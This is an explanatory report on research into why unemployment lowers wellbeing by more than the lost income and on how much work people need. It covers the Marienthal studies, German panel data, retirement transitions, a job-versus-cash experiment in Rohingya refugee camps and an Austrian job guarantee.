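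Pelc's *On Paying Workers to Stop Working* compared an income guaranteed without conditions to one that requires people to stop working. In May 2023, 3,145 Americans rated from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to stop working at their current job if they won a lottery prize that matched their income for life, and how likely they would be to join a government program that paid the same amount on condition that they stopped. The averages were 6.6 for the lottery and 6.3 for the program. The condition seems to have made little difference, although dislike of the government may have hidden its effect. In an earlier survey by Pelc, people were about half a point less willing to stop working for their full salary when the money came from the government than when no source was named.

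The average score of 6.6 in the 2023 survey fits better with the three-quarters who would leave their job in Jacobs's survey than with the third who would stop working in the GSS. However, an average score can't be compared directly with a share of people, and only 54% of the people in the 2023 survey had jobs. Pelc's earlier survey also found that education made no difference to how willing people were to stop working, and income made very little.

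Jacobs also asked workers to imagine that they had lost their job and received a basic income, and let them choose several activities to fill their time. Among status workers, 55% would look for paid work or start a business, as would 46% of intrinsic workers, 46% of community workers and even 39% of transactional workers. Volunteering or caring for family attracted 57% of intrinsic workers and 46% of transactional workers. Jacobs writes that transactional workers would "functionally retire", because 79% chose leisure, rest or travel. But many of them must have also chosen paid work, volunteering or caring for family.

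These plans change what the reservation incomes mean. A worker who earns $50,000 might accept $30,000 a year to quit, expecting to find another job that pays $40,000. If she could keep the guaranteed income, she would then have $70,000 a year. Her answer shows that she would leave her current job, but not how she would feel with no job at all. This may partly explain why status workers, who were the most confident of finding a comparable job, accepted the lowest offers.

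Suppose that £7,000 of the £11,000 Maria would gain by leaving came from the chance of finding day work. If AI made other jobs scarce, she would lose that chance. Leaving would then be worth only £4,000 to her, and her reservation income would rise to £25,000 + £6,000 − £4,000 = £27,000, so her full pay would no longer compensate her for leaving. The survey could therefore greatly understate what people would lose if automation reduced the number of jobs overall. It is a better guide to what they would lose if they could find another job.

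The lowest offer people could choose was 60% of their salary, so those who would leave for a third of it look more attached to their jobs than they are. The median for status workers who accepted an offer is at this minimum, and the true figure may be lower. Tax could have the opposite effect. Jacobs doesn't say whether people were to imagine paying tax on the guaranteed income. A worker who takes home 80% of her salary and assumed the income was tax free would have seen an offer of 80% as her full pay. Accepting it would show only that she values her free time at least as much as everything her job gives her besides pay.

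Jacobs works at Google DeepMind, which develops AI and supported the survey. The company has an interest in how governments respond to automation, but it is hard to tell which way this would bias the results. Evidence that most people would happily leave their jobs might make automation seem harmless, but the paper emphasizes what they would lose. Readers should probably reach a different conclusion, and the paper reports the medians and refusal rates in enough detail for them to do so.

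The greatest uncertainty is whether people know how they would feel. All the offers were hypothetical, and people who accepted one were imagining leaving by choice. They could pick the moment, say goodbye and tell their friends they got a good deal. A worker whose employer replaces her with software has the same free time and perhaps the same income, but she did not choose to leave, and she may feel that nobody needs her skills.

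## Why unemployment lowers wellbeing by more than the lost income

When the flax mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed at the start of the Great Depression, most families lost their work and their income together. By 1932, nobody had a job in three-quarters of them. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel went there to study what unemployment did to people. Unlike the workers in Jacobs's survey, the villagers had not chosen to leave their jobs and did not have to imagine life without one. (Marienthal has recently been the site of a job guarantee.)

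The villagers had far more free time than before and did less with it. Susskind recounts that they took out fewer library books, left their political parties and stopped going to cultural events. The unemployed men walked more slowly in the street and stopped more often. Many villagers said they longed to return to the factory, and not just for the wages. The economist Rätzel (2009), in *The Economics of Happiness*, quotes one who felt that "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

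Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides pay. It structures the day, gives people regular contact with others outside their family, links them to goals larger than their own, gives them status and identity, and forces them to be active. Maria, the invented care worker, gets all five. She sleeps around her shifts, she has colleagues to talk to, the residents depend on her, she has an answer when someone asks what she does, and she has to leave the house even when she would rather not. In Jahoda's theory, she would lose all of this with her job even if the government replaced her whole wage.

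Marienthal can't show how much those losses matter, because the villagers were also very poor. Worry about feeding their children may well have made men walk slowly and lose interest in politics. To separate the effect of losing a job from the effect of losing income, researchers need to observe many people whose income and employment change by different amounts.

### How much income would offset unemployment

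Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998), in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same people every year, to follow West German men aged 20 to 64 from 1984 to 1989. Men who went from a job to unemployment rated their lives 1.19 points lower out of 10 than the year before, and men who went from unemployment to a job rated them 1.12 points higher. The ratings of men who kept working changed by only 0.1 points.

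Unemployment cut German workers' incomes by an estimated 40% to 50%, which could explain some of the fall. Winkelmann and Winkelmann therefore estimated an equation that can be written as:

S = a + b × U + c × log(Y) + other factors + chance

S is life satisfaction. U is 1 if the man is unemployed and 0 if he has a job, and Y is his household's income after taxes and benefits. The logarithm means that each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. The term a differs for each man and captures whatever stays the same about him, such as a gloomy temperament, so the equation in effect compares each man with himself in other years. Because income has its own term, b measures how much unemployment changes a man's satisfaction when his income stays the same.

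Their estimates were −0.958 for b and 0.130 for c. The units mean little on their own, because S is an index of how likely a man is to rate his life above 7, but the two numbers can be compared with each other. To find the income that would offset unemployment, suppose the man's income is multiplied by k. He is as satisfied as before if the gain from the money equals the loss from unemployment:

0.130 × log(k) = 0.958, so log(k) = 7.4 and k is about 1,600

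A household living on €3,000 a month would need nearly €5 million a month to offset the effect of unemployment on wellbeing. Winkelmann and Winkelmann give a smaller figure, an increase of roughly seven times, because they read the ratio of 7.4 directly as a percentage increase, which works only for small changes. But even eight times the original income is hard to believe when the typical worker in Jacobs's survey would leave their job for 80% of current pay.

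The result is so large mainly because the calculation divides by the estimated effect of income on wellbeing, which is very small. Comparing a man with himself over a few years captures only the effect of short-term changes in his income, and errors in reported income shrink the estimate further. The calculation also assumes that the formula holds for income increases far larger than any the men in the survey experienced.

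Knabe and Rätzel (2011), in *Quantifying the psychological costs of unemployment*, identify another problem with the usual calculation. It counts only the immediate benefit of extra income, but people who receive extra money while unemployed can save some of it and spend it after they find work, which makes them more satisfied later too. To include that later benefit, they added each person's average income over at least ten years to the calculation, as a measure of long-run income. The table uses the figures in Rätzel's thesis, which includes an earlier version of the study.

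| Comparison | Effect of unemployment | Effect of log income | Income needed, as a multiple of current income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winkelmann and Winkelmann, each man with himself | −0.958 | 0.130 | about 1,600 |
| Winkelmann and Winkelmann, different men with one another | −0.892 | 0.230 | about 48 |
| Knabe and Rätzel, current income only | −0.567 | 0.380 | 4.4 |
| Knabe and Rätzel, current and long-run income | −0.566 | 0.836 | 2.0 |

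Within each study, the estimated effect of unemployment hardly changes between methods. Nearly all the difference comes from the estimated effect of money, which is much harder to measure. Knabe and Rätzel's lowest figure could also be too low. A person's long-run income doesn't vary from year to year, so its effect has to be estimated by comparing richer people with poorer ones, and richer people may be more satisfied for other reasons, such as having more secure jobs.

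Estimates of the monetary value of unemployment's harm are therefore very uncertain, but every one implies that replacing all of a worker's lost income would leave most of the harm in place. Rätzel estimates that if unemployment reduces people's income by 40%, the non-pay loss is twice as large as the income loss for men and about a third larger for women.

This seems to contradict Jacobs's finding that about three-quarters of workers would leave their job for their full salary or less. But those workers were imagining a choice, whereas the unemployed Germans had mostly not chosen to leave and had not yet found other work. Workers may also underestimate how much they would mind not working, or they may care about things that a rating of their life does not capture.

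### Whether unhappiness causes unemployment

Unhappy people may be more likely to lose their jobs, which would make unemployment look more harmful than it is. Winkelmann and Winkelmann found a small difference in life satisfaction before men lost their jobs. In 1984, employed men who were unemployed in a later year of the survey rated their lives 7.3 on average, compared with 7.6 for all employed men. Men who were already unemployed averaged 5.6, so most of the gap appeared after men were out of work.

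Comparing each man with himself over time removes the effect of lasting differences in temperament, but it doesn't rule out that a man became depressed first and lost his job because of it. Winkelmann and Winkelmann found that satisfaction fell at least as much among men who had lost their jobs involuntarily (by 1.4 points) as among those who had left voluntarily (by 0.9). However, they counted "trouble with supervisor" as an involuntary reason, and a depressed worker is more likely to have such trouble.

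Plant closures provide a better test, because a company that shuts a factory dismisses cheerful and miserable workers alike. Kassenboehmer and Haisken-DeNew (2009), in *You're Fired! The Causal Negative Effect of Entry Unemployment on Life Satisfaction*, found that closures strongly reduced women's life satisfaction in both east and west Germany, beyond the general effect of unemployment. Chadi and Hetschko, in *Income or leisure?*, compared 194 Germans who were out of work after a plant closure with similar people who had kept their jobs, and found a clear fall in life satisfaction. Unhappiness beforehand can't explain much of the fall, although some workers presumably saw the closure coming and left early, and those who quickly found another job are not among the 194.

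Chadi and Hetschko also examined satisfaction with separate parts of life. After the closures, people were 0.7 points more satisfied with their free time than they would otherwise have been, and were also more satisfied with their family life. They spent about two more hours a day on housework, childcare and similar tasks, and about one more hour on leisure. So the textbook model of labor supply is right that free time has value, even for people who lost their jobs against their will.

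Satisfaction with household income fell by 1.8 points, from about 6. The fall shrank by only 0.3 points for men and 0.4 for women when Chadi and Hetschko allowed for the actual loss of income. People seem to be much less satisfied with a given income when it comes from benefits than when they earn it, which Chadi and Hetschko attribute to a social norm against living off others. Worry about future earnings could produce the same result, but they tested for long-term income losses and concluded that these could not fully explain it.

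Unemployment also harms other members of the household. Nikolova and Ayhan (2018), in *Your spouse is fired! How much do you care?*, studied workplace closures in Germany and found that when one partner became unemployed, the other's life satisfaction fell by at least a quarter as much as the unemployed partner's. The effect was equally strong for husbands and wives.

### The work norm and retirement

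Jahoda's theory and the work norm offer different explanations of why unemployment hurts. If people mainly miss the routine, company and activity of a job, they should suffer until they find these elsewhere. If they mainly suffer from failing to do what others expect of them, they should feel better as soon as nobody expects them to work.

Retirement makes it possible to separate the effects of lacking work and income from the effect of identifying as unemployed. An unemployed man who retires at 62 still has no work and often has about the same income. The main change is that he can now call himself a pensioner. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) followed 696 Germans who had been unemployed for at least two years before they retired and about 2,100 who had been working. It included only people who said they did not plan to return to work.

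| Average life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | Last interview before retiring | First interview after retiring |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term unemployed | 6.12 | 6.47 |
| Employed | 7.17 | 7.16 |

Unemployed people became clearly more satisfied when they retired, while the satisfaction of employed people did not change. Many of the unemployed had little say over when they retired, because German law required people on means-tested benefits to do so as soon as they qualified for a pension. The incomes of the unemployed rose by about 6% on average at retirement, but the result held when Hetschko and colleagues allowed for changes in income, health and family circumstances.

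In a VoxEU column, they conclude that loss of identity accounts for most of the long-term psychological cost of unemployment, because the retirees returned to the satisfaction level they had reported before becoming unemployed. That may overstate its share, since the retirees' gain of 0.35 points is only about a third of the one-point fall that Winkelmann and Winkelmann found among men aged 50 and over who became unemployed. The samples differ, so the true share could be higher, but it is too uncertain to call it most of the cost.

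Retirement removes the expectation to work, but it also brings a secure income for life and an end to job applications. The gain for a typical unemployed man was about 0.3 points, but nearly 0.7 if he had been looking for work, so part of it may be relief at no longer having to apply. In separate research, Knabe and Rätzel found that fear of the future explains a large part of the harm of unemployment. Unemployed women who thought they could easily find another job were no less satisfied than employed women. People with very insecure jobs were less satisfied than unemployed people with good job prospects.

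Evidence from other countries fits the norm explanation somewhat better. *Increases in wellbeing in the transition to retirement for the unemployed* (Ponomarenko, Leist and Chauvel, 2019) followed 2,163 people in twelve European countries and found a similar rise in wellbeing when unemployed people retired. Wellbeing did not change significantly among those who had been homemakers or unable to work because of sickness or disability. These people had no job either, but few people would have expected them to have one. However, they had not been looking for work, so the comparison can't separate the effect of escaping the norm from the effect of no longer having to apply for jobs.

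Chadi and Hetschko measured the norm more directly. They told more than 1,000 Germans about an unemployed person who was offered a job that would hardly change his or her income, and who either took it or refused it. Participants rated how socially appropriate the decision was and earned money if they matched the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report what people in general think instead of their own view. They rated taking the job as appropriate and refusing it as inappropriate, but disapproved less of refusing if the person spent the day on housework and family instead of leisure. The results confirm that the norm exists, but they don't show how much harm it does.

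If unemployment hurts because it breaks a social norm of working, it should hurt less where it is common. Andrew Clark (2003), cited by Hetschko and colleagues, found that the gap in wellbeing between employed and unemployed people in Britain was narrower in regions with more unemployment. If fear of the future were the only cause, the gap might have been wider there, because the unemployed had less chance of finding work. Other researchers have found the same pattern in Australia, Germany and South Africa.

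The gap in satisfaction between employed and unemployed people can narrow even when both groups are worse off, because high unemployment also frightens people who still have jobs. Suppose that employed people in one region average 7.5 and unemployed people 6, while in a region with fewer jobs they average 7 and 5.9. The gap is 1.1 instead of 1.5, but both groups are less satisfied on average. In Rätzel's German results, high regional unemployment hurt both employed and unemployed men, but it hurt the unemployed less.

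Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive avoided this problem by using votes in a Swiss referendum on cutting unemployment benefits to measure the norm. The gap in wellbeing between employed and unemployed people was wider where more people had voted for the cuts. Voters in those places may have differed in other respects, but the result does not depend on how many jobs there were.

Rätzel's findings on working hours also suggest that having a job matters apart from what people do in it. Moving from unemployment into work raised life satisfaction even when the job was only a few hours. Satisfaction peaked at about seven hours a day for men and four for women, and fell with longer hours. If much of the benefit comes from counting as employed, a government could preserve it even if people worked far fewer hours than they do now, as long as a short job still counted as a proper one.

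### How unemployed people feel during the day

Jahoda's theory also implies that unemployed people have worse days. *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues, 2010) tested this in Germany by measuring experienced wellbeing. Participants divided the previous day into episodes, such as eating breakfast or driving to work, and rated how they felt during each one. The researchers then averaged the ratings, giving longer episodes more weight.

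Unemployed people rated their lives lower than employed people did, and they reported fewer positive feelings when doing similar things. But over the whole day, the two groups felt about equally good. This is possible because employed people spend much of the day at work, which they enjoy less than most other activities. If an employed man spends eight hours at work, which he rates 4 out of 10, and eight hours on other things, which he rates 8, his average is 6. An unemployed man who spends all sixteen hours on those other things but rates them only 6 has the same average.

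British data give similar results. Hoang and Knabe (2020) found in *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being* that work was among the least enjoyable activities of an employed person's day. In the published article (Hoang and Knabe, 2021), they add that comparisons of weekdays with weekends also link the freedom to choose how to spend one's time with feeling better. Unemployed people nevertheless rated their lives substantially lower than employed people did. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers wrote that "most unemployed people seem able to enjoy their days", but that being asked about their lives reminds them of what is missing.

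The findings do not all agree. Alan Krueger and Andreas Mueller found that unemployed Americans felt more sadness and pain over the day as a whole. *Social contacts, unemployment, and experienced well-being* (Hoang and Knabe, 2025), a later analysis of British data, found that unemployed people tended to feel worse than employed people during the same kind of activity, partly because they were more often alone. They spent slightly more time with family and friends but had no colleagues to see. This supports one item on Jahoda's list, contact with people outside the family.

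The rest of the list needs some revision, because routine and forced activity can't be essential to a pleasant day if people without them feel about as good on average as people who have them. Unemployed people seem to lack mostly the things they think about when they judge their lives as a whole, such as status, prospects and the sense that they are doing what is expected of them. The villagers of Marienthal looked much worse off than unemployed Germans and Britons do today, but they also had far less money.

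The harm a government sees in unemployment depends on how it measures wellbeing. A displaced worker who kept her full income might feel little or no worse during the day, but she would rate her life much lower. Neither her daily feelings nor her life rating would show whether she still feels useful.

### Which workers suffer most

Men suffer more from unemployment than women, at least in Germany. Rätzel estimates that the effect is about a third larger for men. By his method that counts long-run income, men would need 128% more income to offset the effect, and women would need 74% more. Chadi and Hetschko found that men's satisfaction with household income also fell further than women's after a plant closure, while both sexes were about equally pleased with the extra free time.

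The work norm may explain part of this difference. In Chadi and Hetschko's experiment, participants disapproved more of a man than of a woman for turning down a job to enjoy leisure, but not for turning one down to do housework or look after family. Among the long-term unemployed, men became more satisfied when they retired, but women who had not been unemployed before hardly did. If women face less pressure to have a job, they have less to gain when retirement ends that pressure. These differences may already be shrinking, since far more German women work now than in the 1980s, when some of the data were collected.

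The effect of age is less clear. In Winkelmann and Winkelmann's equation, unemployment did the most harm to men under 30 and the least to those aged 50 and over. Neither age group adapted to unemployment. Men who had been unemployed for a long time were about as dissatisfied as those who had just lost their jobs, and Rätzel found the same for both men and women.

Few of these studies compare cleaners with accountants, although that comparison would best show whether elites misjudge other people's work. The best evidence is a review of more than 300 studies of unemployment and mental health by Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser (2009). They found that unemployment distressed blue-collar workers more than white-collar workers, which is the reverse of what the overrating claim predicts. But most of the studies did not hold income constant, and a laborer usually has less saved than an office worker,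 so money may explain some of the difference.

By contrast, a 1994 British study by Andrew Clark and Andrew Oswald found that losing work was associated with more distress among highly educated people. The two results are hard to reconcile, since educated people tend to have white-collar jobs, and neither shows how much of the harm comes from losing meaningful work. Together they are not good evidence that professionals lose much more from unemployment than other people do.

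### If most people had no job

Nearly all these studies were done in societies where most adults work, so Susskind's doubt applies to them. He suggests that people may find meaning in whatever they spend most of their time doing, which at present is work, and that they could find it in something else if they had to.

Retired people are the best evidence for this view, because nobody expects them to work and those who retire from a job are on average as satisfied afterwards as before. In Winkelmann and Winkelmann's equation, men aged 50 and over who had left the labor force were also no less satisfied than employed men of their age. But retired people can look back on decades of work, and most of their friends have stopped working too. Men between 30 and 49 who were out of the labor force, and so not officially unemployed, were considerably less satisfied than those with jobs.

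Unemployment was normal in Marienthal, yet people still became apathetic. If the norm of working depended only on what the neighbors were doing, it should have weakened quickly. However, the villagers had lost their jobs only recently, they were poor, and people elsewhere in Austria still expected a healthy man to work. A single village can't show what would happen if a whole country had little paid work but plenty of money.

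South Africa is a better test of whether the norm survives, because mass unemployment has lasted for decades and about a third of the labor force is out of work. The evidence is mixed. Nattavudh Powdthavee found, as Clark had in Britain, that the gap in wellbeing between employed and unemployed South Africans was narrower where more people were unemployed. But Hannah Dawson and Elizaveta Fouksman interviewed unemployed South Africans and found that many, including some with little prospect of ever finding a steady job, still believed people should earn their money by working and worried that cash without work would make others lazy.

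The norm can therefore outlast the jobs it depends on, perhaps by a generation or more. In an ordinary recession, economists worry about the norm weakening, since people who no longer feel bad about being unemployed may not look for work when jobs return. If the jobs are not coming back, a weaker norm would spare people much unhappiness. But AI is unlikely to displace most workers at once. Like the unemployed Germans in these studies, the first people to lose their jobs would live among neighbors who still had theirs, and they would probably suffer in the same way.

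## What happens when people without work are given jobs

Studies of unemployment have to estimate how much of the harm comes from lost income. An experiment can avoid this by giving some unemployed people a job and others the same income without one.

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment in the Rohingya refugee camps of Bangladesh that gave some people a part-time job and others the same amount of cash. The job improved people's mental health, while the cash had little effect. A job guarantee in Marienthal, Austria, also made long-term unemployed people better off, though no comparison group received equal cash.

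### A job or the same money in a refugee camp

About 780,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in late 2017 to escape ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. Bangladesh doesn't allow them to take formal jobs, and military checkpoints make it risky to look for informal work outside the camps. Hussam and colleagues recruited 745 refugees aged 18 to 45 who had not worked in the previous two weeks. These refugees spent about eight hours a day on leisure, much of it napping or sitting idle, and 78% screened positive for depression on a standard questionnaire.

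The researchers randomly assigned blocks of the camps to three groups. For eight weeks, people in the control group received 50 taka (about $0.60) a week for answering a five-minute survey. The cash group received 450 taka ($5.30) a week for the same survey, enough to at least double what a refugee could normally consume. The work group earned 150 taka a day for an average of three days a week, also a total of 450 taka. Comparing the work group with the control group gives the combined effect of a job and its pay, while comparing it with the cash group gives the effect of the job alone.

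Workers walked around their block four times a day and recorded what fifteen of their neighbors were doing. They made tally marks under pictures of activities such as praying, napping or queuing for rations, so they did not need to be able to read. The work took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told them that aid organizations would use the information to improve their services, and checked the sheets for mistakes. At least 98% of the workers completed their sheets every week.

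The table shows how much each group improved compared with the control group, in standard deviations. A gain of 0.24 would move an average person above about 59% of the control group.

| Measure | Job | Cash | Clear difference between job and cash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less depression | 0.24 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Less stress | 0.24 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Sense of control over one's life | 0.23 | 0.04 | Yes |
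| Sense of stability | 0.25 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 | Yes |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 | No |
| Social contact | 0.17 | 0.08 | No |

On an index that combines all seven measures, the job raised wellbeing by 0.21 and cash raised it by 0.06. Hussam and colleagues conclude that the job helped about four times as much as cash. That ratio is imprecise, because the true effect of cash could be anything from slightly negative to about 0.15, but it is much more certain that the job helped more than cash.

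The job reduced depression more (0.24) than a year of weekly counseling had for Rohingya mothers in the same camps (0.15). But at the end of the experiment, about 74% of workers still screened positive for depression, compared with 84% of the control group.

Life satisfaction rose nearly as much with cash as with a job. This is almost the reverse of the German findings, in which unemployed people rated their lives lower than workers did but felt about as good during the day. The work norm may explain part of the difference. Few people in the camps have a job, so a refugee without one may see little reason to rate her life lower because of that.

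### Why most of the refugees would work for nothing

After the eight weeks, the researchers unexpectedly offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. They then drew a wage at random, and workers got the job only if that wage was at least as high as the one they had named. Workers therefore had a reason to answer truthfully, because asking for too much could lose them the job and asking for too little could commit them to a wage they did not want.

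About 70% were willing to work for nothing (the paper's abstract gives 66%). The researchers then offered these people up to 200 taka, more than a day's wage, to answer a short survey instead of working. By the paper's estimate, 55% of all the workers valued the job enough to turn down the 200 taka and work unpaid. Nearly everyone who had wanted the extra week completed it.

In Jacobs's survey, by contrast, the typical worker would leave their job for 80% of their pay. Much of the difference is probably because those workers would gain a lot of free time by leaving, whereas a refugee who already has eight hours of leisure gains little from two and a half more. Working unpaid for a week is also a much smaller sacrifice than working unpaid for a year.

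Some of the refugees may have hoped that working for free would lead to a paid job. Hussam and colleagues tested whether this hope explained the gains in wellbeing by giving half the participants a certificate to show future employers. The certificate made no difference to how workers felt. Six weeks after the experiment, former workers were also no more likely than the cash group to have a job or expect one.

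There is mixed support for Jahoda's theory that jobs benefit people by providing things like routine and social contact. Some workers received a calendar marked with their working days, while others learned their schedule week by week, and both groups felt about the same. But both groups had jobs, so this comparison can't show whether the routine of working helps. People who had been idle for longer each day before the experiment did not gain more from working. People given jobs had only about half a conversation more per day than people given cash, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

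Workers' sense of their value to their family is a more promising explanation. The researchers asked people to rank themselves against the most valuable person in their family, and workers ranked themselves clearly higher than the cash group did. This difference came almost entirely from men. Cash did not reduce men's depression, and men who received it ranked themselves slightly lower than the control group did, though this could be due to chance. Women benefited from both the job and the cash, with no clear difference between the two. The work norm, which applies mainly to men in this community, could explain the pattern. But only about 220 women took part, all with their husbands' permission, and the overall benefit of the job did not clearly differ between men and women.

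Doing the work also seems to matter, in addition to having a job. In the weekly survey, workers reported lower wellbeing and more stress the longer it had been since they last worked, with wellbeing falling by about 0.1 standard deviations a day. If only being employed mattered, a few days off should have made no difference.

This experiment is the best evidence in favor of the underrating claim, because it shows that a simple, low-status job can do people good that the same money does not. But it has several limits:

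- **Few alternatives.** Most people displaced by AI in a rich country could volunteer, study, travel or look for another job. The refugees could do little of this, which probably made work more valuable to them.
- **Willing workers.** Only people who were willing to work for two months could join, and everyone offered the job took it. The results don't show what work would do for people who would rather not have it.
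- **Disappointment.** Participants knew about all three groups and watched the random draw. People who missed out on a job may have felt worse as a result, which would exaggerate the job's benefits.
- **A good job.** The work was light and part-time, the employer was kind, and workers believed it had a purpose.

The last limit is also relevant to whether a job has to be useful. Hussam and colleagues invented this job for their experiment, and they point out that the refugees could have organized something similar themselves. An artificial job can therefore improve people's mental health, at least for two months and if they believe that somebody needs the results. Such a job might not help a clerk who knows that nobody will read her reports.

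### The job guarantee in Marienthal

In Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, the public employment service of Lower Austria guaranteed a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. The program ran from October 2020 to March 2024. Kasy and Lehner (2025), who helped design it, evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

Participants first had about eight weeks of training, which they had to attend to keep their unemployment benefits. They could then refuse a job offer without losing benefits, but nobody refused. Of the 112 people eligible over the life of the program, 80 got a job: 45 took social enterprise jobs that the program itself created, 22 took subsidized jobs with ordinary employers, and 13 found ordinary jobs without a subsidy.

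The social enterprise employed carpenters, tailors, gardeners and renovators, among others, and tried to fit each job to the person. Werner V., aged 60, had made more than 600 job applications in three years. He began working with the municipality and the local museum to document the history of Marienthal. Michaela P. did an internship in the office of a funeral parlor, where her employer noticed that she could paint. She got a permanent job there and now also decorates urns. These examples come from the program's own account, so they probably show it at its best.

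Kasy and Lehner made three comparisons:

1. They matched the first 62 participants in pairs by age, sex, education, health and work history, and chose one of each pair at random to start four months earlier. In February 2021, they compared people who had started work with those who were still in training.
2. They compared participants with long-term unemployed people in three similar towns that had no job guarantee.
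3. They compared unemployment in Gramatneusiedl with a weighted average of similar towns, to see whether the program took jobs from other residents.

The random comparison is the most reliable, but only 43 people answered most of the wellbeing questions. The table gives their average scores on scales from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The last column shows the probability of a gain at least this large if the program had no effect.

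| Measure | Early starters | Late starters | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 3% |
| Being active | 0.67 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Social interaction | 0.65 | 0.57 | 12% |
| Shared purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 16% |
| Structured time | 0.72 | 0.67 | 17% |
| Wellbeing | 0.73 | 0.58 | 3% |
| Fewer anxiety symptoms | 0.81 | 0.76 | 31% |
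| Fewer depression symptoms | 0.69 | 0.64 | 31% |

Kasy and Lehner combine the first six measures, which follow Jahoda's theory, into one index. It rose from 0.57 to 0.68, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. Their conclusion that the program had large effects on time structure, social contact and shared purpose is less secure, because none of these gains is clear on its own. The gain in wellbeing is also less certain than the 3% suggests, because they tested only for a benefit. Testing for harm as well would roughly double that figure.

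The early starters also had higher incomes, about €1,280 a month compared with €890 for those still waiting. Nearly a third of the gain in the combined index comes from lower financial strain, which cash would presumably also reduce. Kasy and Lehner acknowledge that they had no group that received the same income without a job, but they doubt that an extra €390 a month could explain such large effects.

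Their follow-up in February 2022 gives this view some support. By then, participants earned only about €140 a month more than unemployed people in the comparison towns, down from about €390 a year earlier. Yet their advantage on the combined index was at least as large as before (0.13 against 0.12). If the benefits had come mainly from higher income, they should have shrunk. Participants also rated their social status higher, although they were not clearly less anxious or depressed and did not have more social contacts. However, only 30% of the unemployed people approached in the comparison towns answered the survey, compared with 77% in Gramatneusiedl, so the groups may differ in ways the researchers could not correct for.

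Some of the benefits began before people started work. In February 2021, people who were still in training already rated their social status higher than unemployed people in the other towns rated theirs. They may have valued the training itself or the prospect of a job. Either would explain why the early starters had no advantage in social status over the late starters.

The program nearly eliminated long-term unemployment in Gramatneusiedl. Short-term unemployment did not clearly rise, which suggests that the new jobs did not displace existing ones. Over three and a half years, participants spent 555 more days in work than similar people elsewhere. About 93% of those extra days were in subsidized jobs, so the program mostly provided work directly instead of helping people into ordinary jobs.

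According to the accepted journal version of *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), the program cost €237 a month per participant and raised participants' income by €102. Giving participants the money directly could therefore have raised their income more. The case for the program depends on what participants gained besides pay, such as recognition, and on whether their work benefited others.

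In *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026), Kasy and Lehner argue that a job guarantee and a basic income suit different people. In their view, the long-term unemployed benefit more from a job, because cash alone doesn't provide company, status or a structured day. People without such disadvantages may benefit more from the security and autonomy of a basic income. This seems plausible, but no trial has offered both policies to both groups.

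The first participants in the Marienthal trial had been unemployed for an average of about four and a half of the previous ten years, and nearly a third had a recorded health condition. Someone who lost her work to AI last month would probably have more recent skills and more contacts. The trial also compared guaranteed jobs with unemployment, not with the jobs people had lost, so it can't show whether a government can replace the meaning of those jobs.

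*Universal Job Guarantee Boosts Wellbeing* (Lehner and Kasy, 2025) reports that Austria's finance minister announced €50 million for a wider rollout of the job guarantee and that the European Commission is funding more trials.

### Job programs with smaller benefits for health

A much larger Austrian program had less encouraging results for health. It offered up to two years of fully subsidized work to long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the program by comparing people just above the age limit, who could join, with people just below it, who could not. The two groups should otherwise be almost the same.

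Two years after the program ended, participation had raised the share of people in regular, unsubsidized jobs by 43 percentage points. But Ahammer and colleagues found no measurable short-run effect on participants' health and no effects on their families. If unemployment makes people ill, up to two years of work should have improved their health at least somewhat, unless such effects take longer to appear.

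This conflicts less with the Marienthal results than it first seems. Kasy and Lehner also found no clear effect on physical health, anxiety or depression. Their clearest gains were in financial security and recognition, which a study of health could easily miss. But the refugees' depression improved after only eight weeks. The difference may be due to how badly off the refugees were at the start, or to the small number of people in the Marienthal study, which could have hidden even a moderate effect on depression.

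Trials of public works in poor countries are harder to interpret because they did not give a comparison group the same money without work, so the wages could account for any psychological benefits. Hussam and colleagues cite one such trial in Ivory Coast, by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues, among a growing number of studies that find these benefits from employment.

Bad jobs can also harm people. Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon randomly offered factory jobs to applicants in Ethiopia, most of them young women. The jobs hardly raised their incomes, and most people soon quit because they found the work unpleasant and risky. Each month of factory work raised the share with serious health problems by about one percentage point. Unlike the refugees, these applicants could find other work, mostly informal. A guaranteed job is therefore safer if people can refuse it without losing support,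 because those who would be better off unemployed can leave.

### How many hours of work are enough

The refugees benefited even though they worked only about seven and a half hours a week. If such short hours are enough elsewhere, a country without enough work for everyone could divide it among more people.

In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues (2019) used British data to study how many hours of paid work people need to get the mental health benefits of a job, and how many hours bring the greatest benefit. The study followed more than 71,000 people for almost a decade, according to PsyBlog's *The Most Effective ‘Dose’ Of Work For Mental Health*.

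Kamerāde and colleagues found no single best number of hours. For most groups, wellbeing varied little between people who worked 1 to 8 hours a week and those who worked 44 to 48. The benefits therefore seem to level off at eight hours or fewer. The study can't pinpoint where, because it grouped people who worked two hours a week with people who worked eight.

The evidence is mixed on whether women need more hours of work than men. PsyBlog reports that men's wellbeing rose by 30% with eight hours of work, compared with unemployment, and that women needed 20 hours for the same increase. In Rätzel's German study, however, women's life satisfaction peaked at shorter hours than men's. The two studies used different measures in different countries, and neither difference between the sexes is a sound basis for policy.

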